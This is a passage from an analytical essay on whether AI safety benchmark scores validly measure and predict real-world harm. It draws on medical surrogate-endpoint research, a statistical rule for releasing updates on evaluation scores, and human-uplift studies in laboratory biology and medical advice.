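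The copyright prompts differ most clearly from the others. Results on them correlate at only 0.45 with results on the plain prompts and 0.60 with results on the contextual prompts. Stewart and colleagues have a good explanation, which is that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised that text in training.

The case for splitting the non-copyright prompts is weaker. Scores on plain and contextual prompts correlate at 0.785, and without the copyright prompts, a second θ raises the typical probability only from about 75 to 76 percent. A school would probably still give a single mathematics mark if algebra and geometry results correlated that strongly. HarmBench as a whole does not measure one thing, but its 298 non-copyright prompts may come close to doing so.

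The researchers also compared developers. If a single tendency explained everything, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same overall tendency should be equally likely to pass any given prompt, but their chances differed on 13 prompts. When the researchers matched the models separately within each of the three kinds of prompt, only one such difference remained. This suggests that much of the apparent difference between developers came from combining the three kinds of prompt. But the matching used the same prompts that it was checking, so it may have hidden real differences too. The comparison also included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, and models from one company share much of their training.

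### Do tests with the same name agree?

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking a test against other tests. Tests of the same construct should agree (*convergent validity*), and they should agree with one another more than with tests of different constructs (*discriminant validity*). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues adapted this idea by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They dropped eight benchmarks that were too easy or too sensitive to formatting, then compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

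Benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning ranked the models in similar orders, but safety benchmarks on the same subject often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between two benchmarks were close to zero, and some were negative. The same pattern appeared in results on individual questions, where giving each benchmark in a pair its own scale improved predictions by 0.032 for safety benchmarks on the same subject and by 0.012 for capability benchmarks, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

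The correlation between two benchmarks depended more on whether they shared a format (regression coefficient 0.275) than on whether they shared a subject (0.138). When the researchers defined format only by whether a language model grades the benchmark, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of subject disappeared. One refusal benchmark that uses multiple-choice questions ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests, so by Bridgman's argument it should have a different name.

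Some tests may measure something other than what they are named after. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, asks about ambiguous situations. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that just reasons badly. The correlation between BBQ accuracy and reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than the correlation between BBQ accuracy and other bias benchmarks (95 percent interval from 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. A company could therefore improve its published bias score by making the model better at reasoning without making it less biased.

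BBQ may still be a good test of bias. No one has validated the other bias benchmarks either, so those could be the flawed ones. The study also doesn't correct for the general ability that helps a model on nearly every test. Weak correlations aren't always a fault, either. Desai and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into subjects themselves, often from vague descriptions, and "bias" may cover several largely unrelated things. Either way, a good score on one refusal or bias benchmark is weak evidence of a good score on another.

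The method can also provide evidence that a test measures what it is named after. OR-Bench, a test of *over-refusal* (turning down harmless requests), correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with any capability. Models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on over-refusal, as we would expect if some models are simply more cautious than others. If the distress assistant's refusal score improves, it may therefore also wrongly turn away more users.

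### When the label is accurate and still wrong

Even a perfectly recorded outcome can be the wrong thing to score against. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a 1990s project meant to help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Researchers trained programs on records of which patients had died, and one program learned the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. The records were correct, but doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent patients with asthma home.

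The program's label was whether a patient died after the care they actually received, but the doctors wanted to know how likely the patient would be to die if everyone received the same care. Tal calls this kind of mismatch *target specification bias*. More accurate records would not remove it, because no record can show what would have happened under different treatment.

The developer of the distress assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose it builds a program to detect users at risk and scores the program against hospital admissions. If the developer already passes anyone who mentions suicide to a human counsellor, these users may be admitted less often than others. The program would then learn that mentioning suicide is a sign of low risk, and would score well. Another company that wanted to run the assistant without counsellors would need to know how users would fare without them.

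Tal's remedy comes from work on atomic clocks. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory has. Physicists therefore vary the density of the atoms in a clock, calculate how fast it would tick at zero density, and include the remaining doubt in the clock's stated uncertainty. Similarly, a hospital would estimate how asthmatic patients would have fared with ordinary care and report the uncertainty of that estimate. This takes medical knowledge as well as data, and few safety benchmarks come with a comparable estimate.

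### Does a useful score have to measure one thing?

A defender of safety scores could accept all of this and reply that a score can be useful without measuring any single attribute. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors and midwives use to assess newborn babies. It adds points for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. These signs need not rise and fall together, and using the score doesn't require believing that one underlying attribute causes all five. Stewart and colleagues grant that a safety score of this kind can still rank systems overall, and that a ranking is enough for some purposes.

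The reply is sound, and it shows that Borsboom's condition is too strict for many practical uses. But if a score does not measure an attribute, the developer has to show instead that it predicts something people care about. Researchers have compared Apgar scores with whether the babies survived. A composite safety score would need a similar comparison with injuries to users.

A composite score also gives little information about its parts. Suppose one model passes all 100 of HarmBench's copyright prompts and 199 of the other 298, while another passes one copyright prompt and all 298 others. Both pass 299 prompts and score 75 percent. The first model complied with a third of the requests for things like malware and chemical weapons and the second with none, so almost everyone, except perhaps copyright holders, should prefer the second.

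## When can a proxy stand in for the harm itself?

People who survive a heart attack often develop irregular heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die. In the 1980s, many doctors expected drugs that suppressed these beats to save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved three of them, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms, before anyone had tested whether the drugs helped patients live longer. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took one of the three.

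In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers chose heart-attack survivors whose irregular heartbeats a drug could suppress, then randomly gave each patient either that drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3 percent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), according to NEJM Journal Watch's summary of the final results. The drugs did suppress irregular beats, so counting those beats more accurately would not have revealed the danger.

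A count of irregular beats is a *surrogate endpoint*, medicine's version of a proxy. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) define it as a substitute for a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. They report that between 17 and 78 percent of trials use one as the main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. Medical researchers have often later measured the real outcome too, so medicine has a long record of what happens when people trust a proxy.

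### How surrogates fail

Fleming and DeMets wrote in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". They drew four causal diagrams to explain why a marker that correlates with a bad outcome can still mislead people about a treatment.

A surrogate may be a symptom that plays no part in causing the outcome. People in crisis may talk to the distress assistant late at night, for example, but limiting late-night use would not end the crisis. Or the disease may cause harm through several paths, and the treatment may block only the one that runs through the surrogate. An update that removes policy-breaking replies leaves the other paths to harm open, so the reply score overstates the benefit.

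A treatment can also work along a path that bypasses the surrogate. If the developer hires human counsellors and fewer users get hurt, the reply score may not change, and anyone relying on it would miss the improvement. Finally, the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease. Fleming and DeMets considered this last possibility the most important, because such effects are often unintended and unexpected.

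Cholesterol treatments show how much these side effects can matter. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by 10 percent on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent, and overall deaths rose by 1 percent. A later trial found that another drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25 percent and deaths by 30 percent. Lower cholesterol was therefore a good surrogate for fewer deaths with simvastatin, but not with the earlier treatments as a group.

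### Two conditions that neither imply each other nor mean the same

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal condition for a valid surrogate. Let T be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. Then

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Prentice's condition is that once we know a patient's surrogate, also knowing which treatment the patient received does not help us predict the outcome. He also required the surrogate to be informative about the outcome. The condition fails if two patients with the same heartbeat record have different chances of survival because one of them took the drug. Fleming and DeMets note that it is easy to check that a surrogate is correlated with the outcome, but much harder to check that it captures the treatment's whole effect.

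Prentice's condition concerns patients within a trial, but a regulator deciding about a new drug needs to know whether the drug's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) calls this *trial-level surrogacy* and contrasts it with *individual-level surrogacy*, in which patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes.

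One example is breast cancer treated with drugs before surgery, where the surrogate is having no tumour left by the time of the operation. Patients with no tumour left had 44 percent of the other patients' risk of a recurrence or other serious event, so the surrogate is very informative about individuals. But drugs that made more tumours disappear did not predictably keep more patients free of such events. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the surrogate explained only 3 percent of the variation in its effect on survival without such an event (R² = 0.03).

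Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why this can happen. The treatment may affect survival directly. Some patients may have milder disease, which improves both the surrogate and the outcome. Doctors may react to the surrogate, for instance by giving stronger drugs after surgery to patients whose tumours remain, which helps those patients catch up.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proves that Prentice's condition and trial-level surrogacy are independent of each other. Schultzberg, who works at the music company Spotify, uses two small constructions. The first has four kinds of intervention, all equally common:

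| Effect on the proxy | Change in outcome per unit of proxy | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Each intervention affects the outcome only through the proxy, so Prentice's condition holds in every row. Yet someone who sees the proxy rise by 1, or by 2, has only an even chance of guessing whether the outcome improved, because the proxy's effect on the outcome differs between interventions. If every unit of proxy always added half a unit of outcome, the change in the proxy would predict the change in the outcome exactly.

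In the second construction, an intervention raises everybody's proxy and outcome by the same amount, say 2, and people's proxies and outcomes otherwise vary randomly and independently of each other. Across interventions, the effect on the proxy always equals the effect on the outcome. But if two people have the same proxy score and only one received the intervention, that person's expected outcome is 2 points better. Prentice's condition therefore fails, even though the proxy is ideal for choosing among interventions.

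Trial-level surrogacy is the relevant condition for deciding whether to release an update, and it is also the easier one to study for AI systems. Tests of the distress assistant score its replies to simulated users, while injuries happen to real users, so the developer usually doesn't have both a score and an outcome for the same person. To study trial-level surrogacy, the developer needs only the change in score and the change in injuries for each past update.

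### The surrogate paradox

The arrhythmia drugs are an example of the *surrogate paradox*. In this paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and better values of the surrogate are associated with better outcomes, but the treatment makes outcomes worse.

Suppose an update makes the distress assistant more careful and also more agreeable. The share of replies that break the policy falls from 4 percent to 1 percent, and one in ten of those replies hurts somebody. Meanwhile, more users come to depend on the friendlier assistant. If we count each harmful incident once, the result for every 10,000 replies might be:

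| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-breaking replies | 400 (4%) | 100 (1%) |
| Harm from those replies | 40 (0.40%) | 10 (0.10%) |
| Harm through dependence | 20 (0.20%) | 80 (0.80%) |
| Total harm | 60 (0.60%) | 90 (0.90%) |

The proxy improves by three-quarters and total harm rises by half, even though policy-breaking replies are dangerous both before and after the update. A developer who had studied the old version could have correctly found that such replies hurt people, but it wouldn't follow that any update with fewer of them hurts fewer people.

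The change in total harm, in percentage points, is one-tenth of the change in policy-breaking replies plus the change in harm through dependence. Here that is −0.30 + 0.60 = +0.30. The update would have reduced total harm if harm through dependence had stayed below 0.50 percent, but the reply score doesn't show whether it did.

Whether the problem was the proxy or the coverage depends on which harm the score was meant to represent. The score was a good proxy for injuries from bad replies, but not for overall harm to users. Likewise, blood sugar was a good proxy for only some of the harms that mattered for rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that lowered blood sugar but raised fears of heart attacks.

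A direct harmful effect is only one possible cause of the paradox. In *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, VanderWeele (2013) warns that the paradox can arise even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, an article on eye measurements as signs of brain disease, turns his analysis into questions to ask about a surrogate. The questions cover direct harm, confounding, and whether the treatment changes the surrogate in the same people whose outcomes depend on it.

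Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both the proxy and the outcome. Suppose the policy forbids blunt replies, and the assistant is blunt mostly with its most seriously ill users. Blunt replies will then be correlated with more injuries, even if bluntness slightly protects people by sending them back to their friends. Removing the blunt replies will improve the proxy score but lead to more injuries.

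The remaining way a proxy can mislead is that effects may not chain together. A new assistant can reduce bad replies, and bad replies can cause harm, yet the new assistant may not reduce harm. Suppose that of 1,000 replies, 900 go to sturdy users, whom no reply can hurt, and 100 go to fragile users. The old assistant breaks the policy in 4 percent of replies to each group, so it sends 36 bad replies to sturdy users and 4 to fragile ones. The new assistant sends 2 to sturdy users and 8 to fragile ones. The overall rate falls from 4 percent to 1 percent, just as before, but the number of bad replies that could hurt somebody doubles from 4 to 8. In this case the developer could have noticed the problem by scoring the two groups separately.

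### How medicine validates surrogates

Researchers usually validate a surrogate by collecting many trials that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome, then checking how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) judges surrogates by R, the correlation between the two effects (van de Weerdt, Duits and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*). It considers a surrogate highly reliable if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for R is at least 0.85 (R² of about 0.72), and invalid if the upper end is at most 0.70 (R² of 0.49).

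Buyse and colleagues report R² for several surrogates, which makes it possible to see how they would do by these thresholds:

| Surrogate | Final outcome | Trials | R² (95% interval) | By the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tumour left at surgery, breast cancer | Event-free survival | 12 | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.25) | Invalid |
| Disease-free survival, early HER2-positive breast cancer | Overall survival | 8 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) | Undecided |
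| Progression-free survival, colorectal cancer, earlier analysis | Overall survival | 10 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) | Highly reliable |
| Progression-free survival, colorectal cancer, later analysis | Overall survival | 22 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) | Undecided |

Disease-free survival narrowly misses the higher threshold, mainly because eight trials leave a wide interval. Buyse and colleagues still consider it a reasonable main outcome. Using it can also give results years sooner, because it takes about 6 years for 20 percent of these patients to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for 20 percent to die.

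The colorectal results suggest that a validated proxy can become unreliable over time. In the earlier trials, patients whose cancer had progressed had only one family of drugs left to try. Buyse and colleagues think better treatments after progression may have weakened the link between progression and death. A reply score that predicts injuries this year could likewise stop predicting them once users' other sources of help change.

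Many decisions rely on far less evidence than these thresholds require. Wheaton and Bujkiewicz (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*, reviewed cancer appraisals by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England and Wales on which treatments to fund. Of the 47 appraisals, 18 used surrogates, with 37 surrogates in total. Eleven of the surrogates had evidence from randomised trials, 7 had evidence from observational studies, 12 relied on clinical opinion, and 7 had no evidence. Only 6 of the 37 had a reported measure of association, and only 2 had an estimate of what an effect on the surrogate implied for the final outcome. NICE recommended 17 of the 18 treatments, two of them through a special fund for cancer drugs.

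One of those two calculations used a *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real effect on the outcome. Researchers could predict longer survival only if the drug cut the risk of recurrence or death to 77 percent of the risk without it, and the drug cut it to 57 percent. Such a threshold is more useful to a decision-maker than a correlation because it shows how much the surrogate has to improve to predict a benefit.

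*An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) examined 392 FDA approvals of cancer drugs between 2006 and 2023. Researchers later tested 147 of the approvals based on surrogates for an effect on overall survival. Thirty-eight showed a benefit and 109 had not yet shown one. Some of those 109 may still improve survival, because trials may have been too small to detect a benefit or patients in a comparison group may have received the drug later. But the count of 38 may also overstate the benefit, because it included any drug with one positive trial, even if other trials found no effect.

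Of the 392 approvals, 115 were *accelerated approvals*, in which the FDA approves a drug based on a surrogate and requires the company to confirm the benefit afterwards. This is a sensible compromise if the confirmation tests the outcome itself. Elbaz and colleagues complain that it may not, because a company whose drug shrank tumours can confirm the benefit with progression-free survival, which is another surrogate. The FDA also accepts the disappearance of breast tumours for accelerated approval, despite the R² of 0.03, but requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval.

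Requiring a follow-up trial after approval can catch serious mistakes. The FDA conditionally approved flosequinan, a heart-failure drug, because it helped patients exercise. The mortality trial required by the approval found a 43 percent higher risk of death, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug, but patients had already been exposed to that risk. Other approvals based on surrogates turn out well. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) contrasts the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which cleared amyloid plaque without helping patients, with the diabetes drug Jardiance. The FDA approved Jardiance because it lowered blood sugar, and two years later results showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths.

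Blood pressure is another successful proxy. In one large study, a treatment programme that began with diuretics (drugs that make the body shed water and salt) reduced deaths among people with mild hypertension by 17 percent. A later trial in older people confirmed that low-dose diuretics improved survival and reduced heart attacks and strokes. Fleming and DeMets therefore accepted blood pressure as a reliable surrogate when testing low-dose diuretics, but not automatically when testing new kinds of drug, which might have harmful effects of their own. Anyone who validates a safety score on one kind of update should be equally careful about applying it to another.

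Trials with surrogate outcomes also provide little information about harms because, as Manyara and colleagues point out, they are usually small and short. They give an early answer about benefit but leave less time for side effects to appear.

Validation of this kind needs many past trials, but developers may have only one study that measured both the proxy and the harm. Hsiao and colleagues propose a sensitivity analysis for such cases. They take the relationship between surrogate and outcome in an earlier study, generate many slightly different versions of it, and calculate what each would imply for a new treatment. If small differences turn the predicted benefit into harm, the surrogate is not reliable enough to use alone. The analysis doesn't reveal the true relationship in the new study, and its result depends on which differences the researchers consider plausible.

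### A rule for releasing updates on test scores

Technology companies release many small changes, and they often test a change by giving the old and new versions to random groups of users, which is called an *A/B test*. Over time, these tests form a record similar to a series of medical trials. Schultzberg uses such records to decide when a company can skip the A/B test. Under his rule, the company releases a change without an A/B test if it improves the test score enough, drops the change if it worsens the score enough, and runs an A/B test for anything in between.

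His running example is a customer-support assistant. The proxy is the share of sampled replies that a grader judges to resolve the customer's problem correctly. The outcome is the share of problems that stay resolved for seven days without human help. He assumes that past changes raised the proxy by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the outcome by 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. He also assumes that the true effects on the proxy and the outcome have an R² of 0.6, and that the measured change in the proxy has a standard error of 1 point.

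If the effects follow a normal distribution, these numbers determine the rule. The covariance between the effects is √0.6 × 2 × 0.3, or about 0.465. Dividing this by the variance of the measured proxy effect, 2² + 1² = 5, gives a slope of 0.093. For a change that raises the measured proxy by x points, therefore,

predicted effect on the outcome = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

The true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of √(0.09 − 0.465²/5), or about 0.216. The prediction must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.356, to keep the chance of a zero or negative effect at 5 percent. Solving for x gives 3.79 points, which matches Schultzberg's figure. If the company tolerates a 10 percent chance, the threshold falls to 2.94 points.

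A gain of 3.79 points is large when the average change brings 0.5. With the stricter threshold, the company would release about 7 percent of changes on the score alone, drop 2.5 percent, and still have to run A/B tests on the other 90 percent. If R² were 0.3, it would need a gain of 6.28 points and would release one change in 200 without a test. A moderately good proxy lets the company skip few experiments, though skipping even those may be worthwhile.

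R² is hard to estimate because noise in past measurements makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In the running example, an analysis that ignored this noise would find an R² of about 0.24 instead of 0.6. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known measurement error. Even with this correction, simulated companies with 200 past changes sometimes set the threshold too low. In 13 percent of the simulations, more than 5 percent of the changes released on the score alone had no benefit or did harm.

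Other errors do not shrink with more test questions, so a larger test can make the developer more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a language model grades the replies, passing 90 percent of good ones and failing 95 percent of bad ones. If it passes good replies 3 percentage points less often when they are in the new version's style, a real improvement of 2 points can appear as a loss of 0.25 points.

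Pooling different kinds of change can also make a proxy look more predictive than it is. Schultzberg constructs two groups in which the proxy does not predict the outcome within either group, but one group has higher average effects on both the proxy and the outcome. Pooling the groups gives an R² of 0.81. Comparing very different AI models is an extreme version of this. A benchmark may separate good models from bad ones and still be useless for deciding whether a small update to one of them will help.

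Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of headline experiments by an American media site. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Across 183 changes of headline, the corrected R² was 0.023. With the risk set to 10 percent, the rule required an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change had to go to an A/B test. This is weak evidence about language-model graders in general, since a clear headline isn't necessarily enticing. But it is encouraging that the rule let no change skip the test when the proxy was poor.

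Schultzberg's outcomes are product metrics such as clicks and resolved problems. To use the rule for safety, the developer of the distress assistant would need past updates for which it had measured changes in the reply score and in injuries, dependence and worsening delusions. It would have to keep collecting such data after adopting the rule, for instance through randomised audits of released updates, because updates that skip the A/B test produce no outcome data.

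The rule also limits only the chance that an update fails to help, so it treats a slight increase in injuries the same as a disaster. A developer worried about suicide would want to limit the size of the possible harm as well. And the calculation assumes that the next update resembles past ones. If the agreeable update were the first to make users more dependent, the developer could not predict that from even a long record of earlier updates.

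## Do AI safety scores predict what happens to people?

Medical researchers can often check a surrogate measure against a dozen or more trials that also recorded whether patients survived. AI evaluators have many scores, but only a handful of studies that also recorded what people did with the systems. One of the most careful of these studies examined AI help with making viruses, and even it stopped well short of measuring the target harm.

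In early 2025, language models began to beat biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. If such scores predict danger, a beginner with o3 should be able to do laboratory work that a beginner with a search engine can't.

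### Beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came in for four hours a day to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

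All participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no biology training. The researchers told them what to produce but not how, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group each came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a stand-in virus. Four of the people with language models (5.2 percent) completed all three, as did five of those without (6.6 percent).

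In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had expected success rates of 27 percent with the models and 12 percent without. These well-informed people were using their own judgment to infer outcomes from scores, and they got both the success rates and the direction of the models' effect wrong.

The models may still have helped. Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. In the cell-culture task, where success was common, 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent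 interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The benefit was much clearer on written tasks. Scale Labs' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The laboratory study's interval ends just below this range. The comparison is rough because the laboratory study measured completed tasks and this one measured correct answers, but it supports the conclusion of the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) that AI may help novices far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

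Some of the models' ability is lost when novices use them, even before any lab work begins. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22 percent and novices with language models scored 28 percent. The latest models, answering alone, scored between 55 and 61 percent. They probably did better partly because they are newer than those the novices used, but Scale Labs also found that models alone often outperformed novices using models.

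### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The laboratory result may have been weak because the work depends on skills that text can't teach. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues also point out that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

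The models' answers were often wrong, too. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17. In the language-model group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 produced the right DNA, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the lab work.

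Many of the 56, however, had asked for several pieces, only a few of them correct. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, a rate of 41 percent rather than the 21 percent among the 56. The other 31 might not have done as well with the right pieces, since people who choose correctly may also be more careful at the bench. Even within this trial, then, an easily recorded proxy was misleading, because asking for the right pieces didn't show that anyone had used them.

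If the novices' only problem in the trial was poor manual skill, better advice would change little. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models could help novices much more. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and they expect that a new trial could find a larger effect. They may well be right, but they are again predicting how much a model will help people from the quality of its answers, and that kind of prediction failed in 2025.

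By November 2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with that year's models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closest, describing a small trial of the developer's new model, Beam. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Graders checked the plans for 14 things a plan would need to work, but no one tried to carry one out. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, while noting the small sample and a significant outlier. The sample may be too small and noisy to distinguish the two models, but that is a poor reason to conclude that neither is dangerous. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

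New written tests alone can't fill the gap. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer provide information about what the best models can do. Recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that people think matter most for real risks, but that link is a theory that needs to be tested in a trial.

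Trials are slow, and the laboratory study took a team of four more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. Trials are also less expensive than one might expect. METR puts the cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another well-known biology benchmark.

### The same gap with the opposite meaning

In medicine, people worry that an AI system will help too little. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do, such as call an ambulance or wait to see a doctor. Some participants used a randomly assigned language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally turn to.

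| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Participants who used a model did no better than the control group. The study shows that a model can name a relevant condition almost every time on its own and still provide no benefit when a member of the public has to describe the symptoms and interpret the reply. The models are now old and nobody in the study was ill, so the figures don't show how often a current assistant misdirects a sick person.

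Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with simulated patients, and these conversations did not predict the failures either. This weakens the case for relying on the distress assistant's scores, because its tests also use simulated users. A simulated user may describe a problem more clearly than a frightened person would, or read the whole reply when a real person would stop after the first line.

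Developers of health tools know about the problem. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at Google, describes multiple-choice benchmarks as necessary as a starting point but insufficient for validating real-world performance. The team's framework adds automated graders and expert reviewers. Their assessments are closer to how people use a product, but they still judge only the product's output. The paper describes tracking users' health outcomes as a long-term ideal.

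In both the laboratory and the medical study, the score measured a model working alone, and some of the model's ability was lost when a person had to use it. This makes the model look more dangerous than it is when the concern is weapons, and safer than it is when the concern is medical advice. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the gap by always adjusting the score in the same direction.

### When the test understates the effect

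Proxies can also miss real effects. The laboratory trial may be an example, since it is a proxy for what a determined attacker could do. Forty percent of the participants with language models never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have examined it. METR warns that many people are slow to learn how to use AI, and that others can take months to build the tools that make a new model more useful. An eight-week trial will miss some of this learning and tool-building.

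Researchers have found that AI persuasion can have a large effect on behaviour. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured how much real money people donated after an appeal, and AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers. Donations are a much closer proxy for money lost to fraud than refusal rates are, though they don't measure fraud itself. Unlike the biology trial, this study involved no physical skill, and the people being persuaded didn't need to know how to use the model. That may be why the AI systems' ability had such a clear effect on what people did, but two studies on such different subjects can't establish the reason.

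Developers could compare tests with live traffic more often, because they already have both. When OpenAI compared them for GPT-5.6 Sol's replies about self-harm, the model performed worse in the simulated test than in live traffic. But live traffic also shows only what the assistant wrote, not what the person did afterwards.

A proxy can rank systems in the wrong order. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes work by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for humans and then observed the models on related tasks. The models' ranking on the questionnaires did not match their ranking by behaviour. For sexism and racism, models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to behave in more prejudiced ways.

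### Why two good links may not make a chain

Nobody can run a trial in which the outcome is an epidemic. Evaluators therefore hope to show first that a score predicts how well people do some task, and then that success at the task predicts harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports estimates of something like the second step. Forecasters said the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold benefit from language models. They expected much of the benefit in the laboratory not to carry over to outbreaks. This is a reasonable guess, but no data link laboratory success to the likelihood of an outbreak.

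Reynolds argues that even if researchers established both links, they might not be justified in combining them. He uses *projectibility* for the question of whether evidence about observed cases justifies a particular claim about unobserved ones. His main point is that two such inferences can each be justified while the combined inference is not.

Accurate studies can lead to a wrong conclusion when they measure different systems and different failures. Reynolds imagines one study in which a model correctly answers 90 percent of legal questions when given the relevant texts, and another in which lawyers catch 99 percent of the invented citations in memos drafted by a legal research tool. Because both studies are described as covering "legal tasks," a law firm might conclude that reviewed memos will be reliable. But if the tool leaves out a crucial case in 20 percent of its memos, and the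 lawyers check only the citations they can see, a fifth of the finished memos will be defective.

Some vendors of real legal tools made a similarly unsupported inference when they advertised their products as free of invented content because the products searched trusted databases. Reynolds cites a later evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, who found invented content in more than 17 percent of responses from two large providers' tools.

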